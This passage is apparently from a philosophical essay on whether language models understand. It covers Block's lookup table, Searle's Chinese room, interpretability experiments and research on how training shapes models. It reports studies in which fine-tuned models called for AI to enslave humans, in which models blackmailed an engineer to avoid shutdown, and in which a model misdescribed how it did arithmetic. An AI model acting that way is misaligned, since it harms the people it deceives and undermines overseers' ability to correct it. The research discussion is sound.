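Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues came across the clearest case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for computer code and got code with a security hole that the reply did not mention. Afterwards, on a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. It wrote, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The hostility did not appear when the researchers kept the same code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

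A dog trained with the same sausages at the same bridge would form the same habits, whatever its owner said about the purpose of the training. In Betley's experiment, the stated purpose determined how broadly the training affected the model's behavior. Giving someone unsafe code without warning is malicious, unlike giving it to a teacher who asked for it, and the model's later behavior reflected that difference even though nobody had explained it to the model.

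In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues trained models on documents about an AI assistant's values, then trained them to express certain preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One version of the documents attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other to a concern for affordability. Although the cheese training was identical, models trained on the first version went on to express pro-American views on other subjects, while those trained on the second favoured affordability.

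The documents gave no practice in answering political questions, and the examples mentioned only cheese, so the models' later answers depended on combining the two. Dickinson's rats did something similar when they combined what they had learned about a lever with what they had learned about a pellet. But the models used an explanation, which the rats did not need.

Anthropic reported a more practical test in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using invented situations in which a model could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on examples of good conduct in similar situations lowered this only to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the examples also included an explanation of the values behind the conduct. Training on examples in which the model advised people with ethical problems worked about as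 well, even though the model never faced temptation itself in those examples. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A company ran these tests on its own product, and a model may behave better when its input looks like a test. A more basic doubt is that a model could produce all these results without grasping why one attitude supports another. In human writing, certain attitudes appear together, so a character who sabotages a customer's program early in a story is likely to be unpleasant later. The model might have learned which sort of character it should continue, and then produced what such characters tend to say.

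This alternative could explain Betley's result. It fits Li's less well, because ordinary writing does not link cream cheese with both patriotism and thrift, so the documents had to supply the connection. But a defender could reply that the documents created a new association through repetition. An experimenter could test this by training some models on a good explanation and others on a bad one of equal length, with the same values repeated equally often. If the bad explanation worked just as well, the training would have taught an association. If the good one affected more cases, and only those it covered, the models would be working out what follows from it, as the boy by the stove does when he works out that the kettle is hot too.

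### Models as patients

Some researchers have gone back to Colby's idea and treated the machine as the patient. Ashrafian (2016), in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?*, imagined military robots that pass every hardware check but will not fight. One complains of having no energy although its battery is full, and another asks for a priest. He asked whether they would be ill or only imitating illness, and whether we should treat them with therapy or rewrite their code. Rewriting might be quicker, but he worried that it could permanently change the individual it was meant to help.

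In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, published in March 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion, Tobias Spiller and colleagues tested whether text could raise and lower GPT-4's score on a standard anxiety questionnaire. People taking it rate statements such as "I am tense", and scores run from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 at first, which would count as low anxiety in a person. After a prompt containing a traumatic story, such as an account of a military ambush, the average was 67.8. When a mindfulness-style relaxation exercise followed the story, it was 44.4. The researchers also tested a neutral text, a vacuum-cleaner manual, for comparison.

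The scores depended on what the texts were about. But the relaxation exercise, like a hypnotic suggestion, contained no reason to be less worried by the ambush. GPT-4's weights never changed, so every new conversation began at the original score, as every interview with PARRY did. Ben-Zion and colleagues did not claim that the model felt anything.

In *When AI Takes the Couch* (December 2025), Afshin Khadangi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients for up to four weeks. They asked open questions a therapist might ask about early years, relationships and fears, then gave the models psychiatric questionnaires. All three had symptoms of several disorders by the cut-offs used for people, and Gemini's were the most severe. Grok and Gemini described their training as a chaotic childhood spent taking in the internet, with strict parents who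 punished mistakes. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

The developer Anthropic has also commissioned an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The system card, a report published with the model in April 2026, describes about twenty hours of sessions with an outside psychiatrist, who found a relatively healthy personality in good touch with reality. The main concerns were about being alone and lacking continuity, about identity, and about having to perform to be worth something. Because the sessions were an examination rather than treatment, they don't show whether talk could have relieved those concerns.

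The obvious objection to all three is that the models were role-playing. Their training text includes therapy transcripts, memoirs of trauma, the questionnaires themselves and much speculation about how an AI might feel. A model that continues a conversation with a therapist tends to produce what a client would say. Freire and colleagues call it "linguistic pareidolia" when people perceive a mind in text that only resembles what a mind would produce, just as they see faces in clouds.

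Khadangi's results partly support the objection. When ChatGPT and Grok got a whole questionnaire at once, they often recognized it and reported few symptoms, but their symptom scores were much higher when the same questions came one at a time in a therapeutic conversation. A person can also fake answers to a questionnaire, but we can check how he is in other ways, such as by finding out whether he sleeps. Khadangi and colleagues think the stories were too consistent across questions to be mere role-play, but a good actor can also describe a character's childhood consistently, so this is weak evidence.

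An effect on something other than the model's account of itself would be better evidence. In 2023, Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues reported that prompts that raised GPT-3.5's anxiety scores also made its answers more biased on tests of prejudice. This shows the score is connected to other behaviour, but a model playing an anxious person might also give more prejudiced answers as part of the role.

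The objection weakens the claim that the models were anxious or ill much more than the claim that they understood. A performer has to respond to what the texts mean in order to play someone shaken by an ambush and then someone calmed by the thought of a quiet beach. Clinicians can give therapy to anything that answers, including PARRY, so giving an AI therapy would not by itself amount to recognising that it has a mind that can go wrong, contrary to Ashrafian's suggestion. Whether there is a mind to treat depends on how the patient responds to the therapy.

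### Which conditions models meet

A correction in conversation and a change through training do not fare equally well on the four conditions from the footbridge.

| The change should | Correction in conversation | Training on text |
|---|---|---|
| survive paraphrase | mostly does, but tone matters too | does across varied documents |
| reverse with the message | does in simple cases | can fail badly |
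| spread to consequences | partly does | often does |
| depend on support | partly does | largely untested |

Direct alteration is not in the table because it involves no message to paraphrase or support. Standing instructions are text in the prompt, so they should do about as well as a correction, except that developers train models to obey them, often even when the instructions include no reason.

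Training a language model on a false claim can make it believe the claim even when the text says it is false. In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Harry Mayne, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a large open model on documents that told invented stories, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that the stories were false. Across a set of such claims, the model's rate of belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents carried no warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead, the model recognised that the claims were false. It also learned correctly in training when the denial was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win".

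If a model is trained on a hundred warnings that a story is false and ends up believing the story, it has not learned what the warnings said. In this respect, training looks like conditioning, which depends on repeated pairing rather than on what a message means. The same model understands the warnings when it reads them in a conversation, so the fault lies in how training turns text into lasting change. People sometimes make a milder form of this mistake when they remember a claim but forget that it was debunked.

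That makes the cheese experiment harder to interpret. An explanation in a document affected the result of training in one case, but warnings in the documents had no effect in the other. This may be because the explanation ran through the whole text while the warning was placed beside the claim, but nobody has yet shown that.

Withdrawal of support is the condition with the least evidence. Fanous and colleagues measured whether models kept a new answer under pressure, not whether they dropped it when the argument for it was refuted, as the chimpanzees at Ngamba tended to do. To test this in training, researchers could teach a model a principle and the reason for it, then later give it good evidence that the reason was mistaken. If the model stopped only the conduct that depended on that reason, its training would have done what the neighbour did for the man. If it gave up all of the conduct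 or none of it, it would be closer to the dog.

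## What behaviour cannot settle: the lookup table and evidence from inside

Even if the model dropped only the conduct that depended on the mistaken reason, someone could still ask whether it had understood the correction or produced the right behaviour some other way. The tests so far mostly judge a creature by what it says and does. A machine that passed all of them without any intelligence would show that understanding does not consist in passing them.

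### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block describes such a machine. He first improves the view he wants to refute, that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. A definition that relied on human judges would depend on how gullible they were, and ELIZA had shown that people can be very gullible. So he instead defines conversational intelligence as the *capacity* to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A paralysed thinker still has this capacity, though she can't use it.

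Block then imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep those in which the second person's remarks are all sensible. To give the replies some character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth.

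His argument runs:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup-table machine has the capacity, for conversations of any length the programmers choose.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Intelligence is therefore not that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

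Block supports the third premise by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. When we learn his method, we stop admiring his chess, but we don't feel we have changed what we mean by "intelligent".

On Block's view, a designed machine would still have intelligence of its own if its programmers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence is her own despite all that her parents did. The table's lack of intelligence doesn't ultimately depend on its replies having come from people. A table that formed by cosmic accident, as Swampman did, would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only look things up.

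### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that about 10³⁰ of these are grammatical, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of those make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each remark, in a branching tree. But the interrogator would still choose 50 of the 100 sentences, so the tree would need 10⁷⁵⁰ paths.

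Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*. His argument shows that intelligent conversation does not constitute intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it. The table's size even strengthens that evidence. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which took part in the Turing tests, has 405 billion weights. If every weight held a whole conversation, the model would store about 4 × 10¹¹ conversations, a negligible fraction of 10⁷⁵⁰. Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that training does not produce "a table of canned completions", although models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training text.

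Ruling out the lookup table still doesn't leave understanding as the only explanation. People in a long conversation get bored, misread things and ramble. Block suggests that a program that only had to match them might manage with a few stored conversation trees and some of ELIZA's tricks.

Dennett proposed adding to the definition a condition that the system must reply sensibly without its search growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also doubts that the condition is correct, because human brains may only postpone this exponential growth for long enough to be useful, in which case a strict version would count people as unintelligent.

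*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One weakness is that a table finished last year can't give sensible replies about this morning's news. Block had considered that example. Someone who has spent twenty-five years on a desert island can be intelligent without knowing the news, and the programmers could write replies for such a person. He also thinks a table could cover sights and sounds. If an eye sends the brain pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, it can send only finitely many sequences of pictures in an hour, so programmers could in principle list them too. It is hard to see what difference in behaviour would always separate the machine from an intelligent person, since Block can always imagine a bigger table.

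An examiner testing a real machine can't assume that its table is complete. Sloman points out in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) that a huge table might pass a set of tests and fail later, because no finite set of tests shows what a machine would do in untested cases. We rely on friends and colleagues to cope with situations that neither they nor we foresaw. Sloman argues that to rely on a machine in the same way, we need to know the basis of its success so far. This is a practical reason to look inside the machine, even for someone who doesn't care how intelligence is defined.

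### Teaching and correcting a table

The lookup-table machine does very well when a user tries to teach it. If she mentions that her sister's name is Ruth, every stored conversation that begins that way goes on to use the name correctly. She can explain the rules of a new word game and then play it with the machine. If she tells it, in any words, that the inspector condemned the bridge upstream, it will say the footbridge is safe, advise her to avoid the one upstream, and take it all back if she then says she was joking. The programmers foresaw each of these remarks, so the machine's replies meet all four conditions for being changed by words.

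Yet nothing in the table changes when Ruth speaks. The machine only moves to a different place in it. By the next day it has lost her name, though the programmers could have prevented that by listing conversations that last two days. A language model's weights also stay the same while it talks, so a fixed store isn't the only problem. But the model uses the same weights for every remark, while the table has a separate entry for each. If a technician erased every conversation that mentions Bob's love for Ann, the machine would still talk about Ann's love for Bob exactly as before. It can handle both thoughts only because the programmers happened to include both, and Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't accept that a mind could have both abilities by that kind of coincidence.

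The table is also finite, whereas people seem able to talk without limit. Block answers that people die, so nobody could pass a conversation test lasting five hundred years. We could reply that people would keep talking if they had endless time and memory. But that reply requires us to describe the mechanisms behind their speech and imagine them with fewer restrictions, so we would no longer be defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

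### Searle's room

Block objects to only one way of producing conversation and leaves open that a program that works differently might be intelligent. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that no program, however it works, is enough by itself for understanding.

His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

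Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing such a program's work by hand. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and what he hands back the answers. He eventually gets so good at following the rules that his answers match a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English.

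Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because he has everything the computer has and still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. A program deals with the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, which is *syntax*. Understanding also requires *semantics*, a grasp of what the symbols stand for, which syntax can't supply.

The most common answer, the *systems reply*, grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does, including the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do everything in his head. The system would then be just a part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. This doesn't follow, because a part can have something the whole lacks. A hospital doesn't have a medical degree, for example, though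 some of its staff do. Searle's stronger objection is that his opponents give no argument that the system *does* understand, beyond the fact that its answers are right. But neither side has proved much about the system, because the story shows only that the man can run the program without learning Chinese.

It also relies on picturing a man leafing through a rule book, which makes the program seem small. To produce one token, LLaMa-3.1-405B performs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its weights, which would take a man doing one a second more than 25,000 years. We have little idea what to expect of a process that size, so we should be only modestly confident that nothing in it understands. Sloman adds that the man would get tired, bored or careless, so we couldn't depend on his answers as we depend on a speaker's.

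The *robot reply* puts the program in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, to give its symbols the connection to real hamburgers that the room seems to lack. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already admits that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols are still meaningless shapes to him.

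That answer is weaker than it looks. According to the robot reply, a symbol may stand for hamburgers because of how hamburgers cause it and what it causes the robot to do. The man doesn't need to know about those causes, just as no nerve cell in a diner's head needs to know that it is helping her see lunch. The causal connection might still not be enough for understanding, and some philosophers, such as Dretske, would add that the robot must have learned it. But Searle's story doesn't test either idea.

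He thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain. He argues that simulating the brain's nerve signals wouldn't reproduce those powers, because a man could run the simulation by turning taps in a network of water pipes, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. His broader target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role.

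### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send back the sort of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller think it couldn't give her useful advice.

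They conclude that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. This claim is narrower than Searle's because it is about what a learner can get from its evidence. They don't deny that a machine could learn meaning from text combined with something else, such as pictures or tasks.

The bear example was also a prediction about behaviour, and that part of the argument now looks weak, because current models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender can rightly say that the models have read a great deal about bears and the octopus had not, but this means that text alone can convey much of what A needs to know.

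Philosophers and cognitive scientists have also questioned whether meaning requires contact with things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. Someone who has never seen a unicorn can understand the word by knowing how unicorns relate to horses and horns. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested in 2024 that a model's words may refer to things through the community that uses those words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other speakers could tell the difference.

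Putnam's example makes a better case for reference than for understanding, since by his own account he didn't know much about elms. The argument from relations between concepts goes further, but it's less convincing for "red" or "heavy" than for "unicorn". Many recent models also don't depend on text alone. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "language model" for systems that may also process images, and they describe models that act through software and adjust to the results. Such a model has more to learn from than an octopus that only listens to a cable, though much of what it learns about the world still comes from what people wrote.

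### Looking inside a language model

We can inspect the inside of a language model in ways that we can't inspect the inside of a person. Keller and Eisenmann explain why this is still difficult, using three levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. Engineers know the lowest level, the hardware, completely. They also seem to know the highest level, the problem the model solves, because they set it the task of predicting text. They don't know the middle level, the procedure the model uses to get from question to answer. Nobody wrote that procedure, since it emerged in training.

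*Interpretability* research tries to recover the procedure. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that appear when the text is about a particular thing, such as Texas. They may train a simple program to detect whether a sentence is about Texas, or train a second network to break the numbers down into millions of patterns, only a few of which are active at any moment. But a pattern that appears with Texas might play no part in what the model does. So researchers also remove the pattern or swap it for another, much as Anthropic strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and check whether the output changes as it should if the pattern stood for Texas.

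Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it might have learned to associate with those words. But inside the model, the word "Dallas" activated patterns for Texas, and these combined with patterns for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns with patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used patterns for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly reasoning in steps and partly recalling a familiar pair.

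They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same patterns were active in all three languages, including patterns for smallness and for opposites. When they replaced the patterns for "opposite" with patterns for "synonym" taken from an English sentence, the model gave a word meaning "small" in each language. When they replaced the patterns for smallness with patterns for heat, it answered with the word for "cold".

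Block's machine could give all the same answers, but nobody could run these experiments on it. It has no entry for Texas that other entries use, and changing its reply to a question in French would not change its replies in English and Chinese. The experiments are therefore direct evidence that the model works differently from a table. The experiment with opposites also bears on paraphrase, because it shows part of what different wordings have in common inside the model.

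The evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues traced these routes in a simplified substitute for the model, but intervened in the model itself. They reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The company was also studying its own product. And the results don't answer Searle, who would say that a pattern for Texas is one more shape the machine handles by rule. They show how the model's internal states relate to one another, which matters for Block's argument, but not what connects any of those states to Texas itself.

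Other research has looked for understanding inside a network and failed to find it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if the network had already learned Newton's law of gravitation. But the forces it predicted did not obey that law, and the formula that fitted them best made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

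The network coped with new solar systems, so it was not a table like LOOK-UP, but it didn't contain anything like the law in EQUATION either. It may have relied on many rules of thumb that work only for orbits. If so, it could still have understood something. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately long before Newton explained them, and he had a good grasp of how planets move. But Kepler's laws were few and held for every planet he knew, and nobody has found anything so orderly in the network.

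### Knowing the definition

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two groups of internal patterns. One estimates the size of the sum. The other works like a small lookup table and supplies the last digit, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, rather than the method it had used.

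*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a wider gap between explaining and doing. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

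The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* measures how often a model that has defined a concept correctly then fails to apply it. It averaged 55% for identifying examples of the concept, and 40% both for producing examples and for editing them.

We can test whether a student understands a concept by asking a few questions, because people who misunderstand it tend to get some of them wrong. If a model can answer them all correctly and still misuse the concept in ways no person would, its correct answers are much weaker evidence that it understands.

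The 55% is scaled so that guessing would score 100%, which means the models got only about 28% of those yes-or-no questions wrong. Some failures may also have little to do with the concept. A model that processes "appiness" as a single token has less direct access to how words sound than a child who says them aloud. The comparison with people also overrates people. Plenty of students can define a cognitive bias and miss an example of it, and most people who understand the rule in Wason's card task still turn over the wrong card. Stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, but they do show that a good definition was weak evidence of understanding in those seven. An examiner can ask for more than a definition, and the researchers tried a stricter version that also required several correct classifications before they credited a model with the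 concept.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found that language models can make choices that work while explaining them wrongly, and the reverse. In one task, the models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. What makes the result faster is mostly hidden, and the models' choices worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other task, they chose settings for training a neural network, where the relevant measurements are visible, and their explanations were right more often than their choices worked, by 30 points. Two tasks are too few to be certain that visibility made the difference, and the combined gap of 61 points could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 91.

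He concludes that neither success nor a correct explanation is enough for understanding, and that the action must also be *based on* the explanation. That requirement is reasonable when someone claims to have acted on a stated reason. It would be too strict for understanding in general, since a good cyclist understands how to take a corner even if her account of the physics is wrong. Like Block's argument, it is a reason to look beyond the output, and intervening inside a model is one way to find out whether an action rests on an explanation.

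### Which inner organisation would count

It is easier to say that a lookup table lacks understanding than to say what it would need in order to understand. Block says that its processing isn't rich enough. He thinks richness may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits he can't say much more. He compares himself to someone given a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive, who can reject the definition without having a better one.

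This modesty helps Block answer the charge that judging intelligence by internal processing favours creatures like us. He imagines Martians who trade with us, publish in our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds, psychologists discover, work on principles quite different from ours. Block says that concluding the Martians aren't intelligent would be crude prejudice. But we can refuse to count one kind of processing as intelligent without insisting on our own kind, just as we can say that no bird is made of paper without saying which materials a bird must be made of.

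The charge is harder for Searle to answer. He also allows that Martians might understand with brains made of different stuff, and compares the question to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But we know what photosynthesis produces, so we could check whether another chemical produces it. Searle doesn't say how to check whether a Martian brain has the right powers. He ascribes mental states to dogs partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours, which would hardly help us decide about a creature with none of them.

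Sloman thinks "understanding" covers a cluster of abilities, such as combining symbols by rules, using them to refer, detecting errors in stored information, drawing inferences and forming goals. Even an ordinary computer has a few of these, since some of its symbols reliably direct it to places in its own memory. He regards disagreement over which abilities *real* understanding requires as mostly a dispute about a word. But he thinks a machine without its own desires would lack something important, because what people understand matters to them. He accepts that such a machine could be an obedient servant, but thinks we shouldn't let it look after children.

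Lin separates understanding as competence at particular tasks from human-like understanding, and recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably do. That question helps someone decide whether to use a model, but it doesn't distinguish the model from Block's table, because the table would be perfectly competent at conversation.

They differ in whether the same parts contribute to many answers, a distinction that makes no reference to brains. Each success in the table is separate, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same patterns for Texas or smallness in many answers, and changing one of them changes the answers that depend on it. This reuse explains how a system can cope with cases it has never met, which was Sloman's worry, and a Martian could have it in some form we have never seen. It can't be sufficient, since a short program for interpreting "la mère de la mère de Jean" also reuses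 its rules. It is also compatible with looking things up. Most adults remember that seven eights are fifty-six without working it out, but they can also count seven rows of eight chairs and notice if the remembered answer is wrong.

A critic might say that even this test favours creatures like us, who reuse the same internal parts for different tasks because we can't store everything. A being with unlimited memory wouldn't need to, because it could look up every answer in a table. But unless that table came about by accident, somebody must have worked out the answers in it without looking them up.
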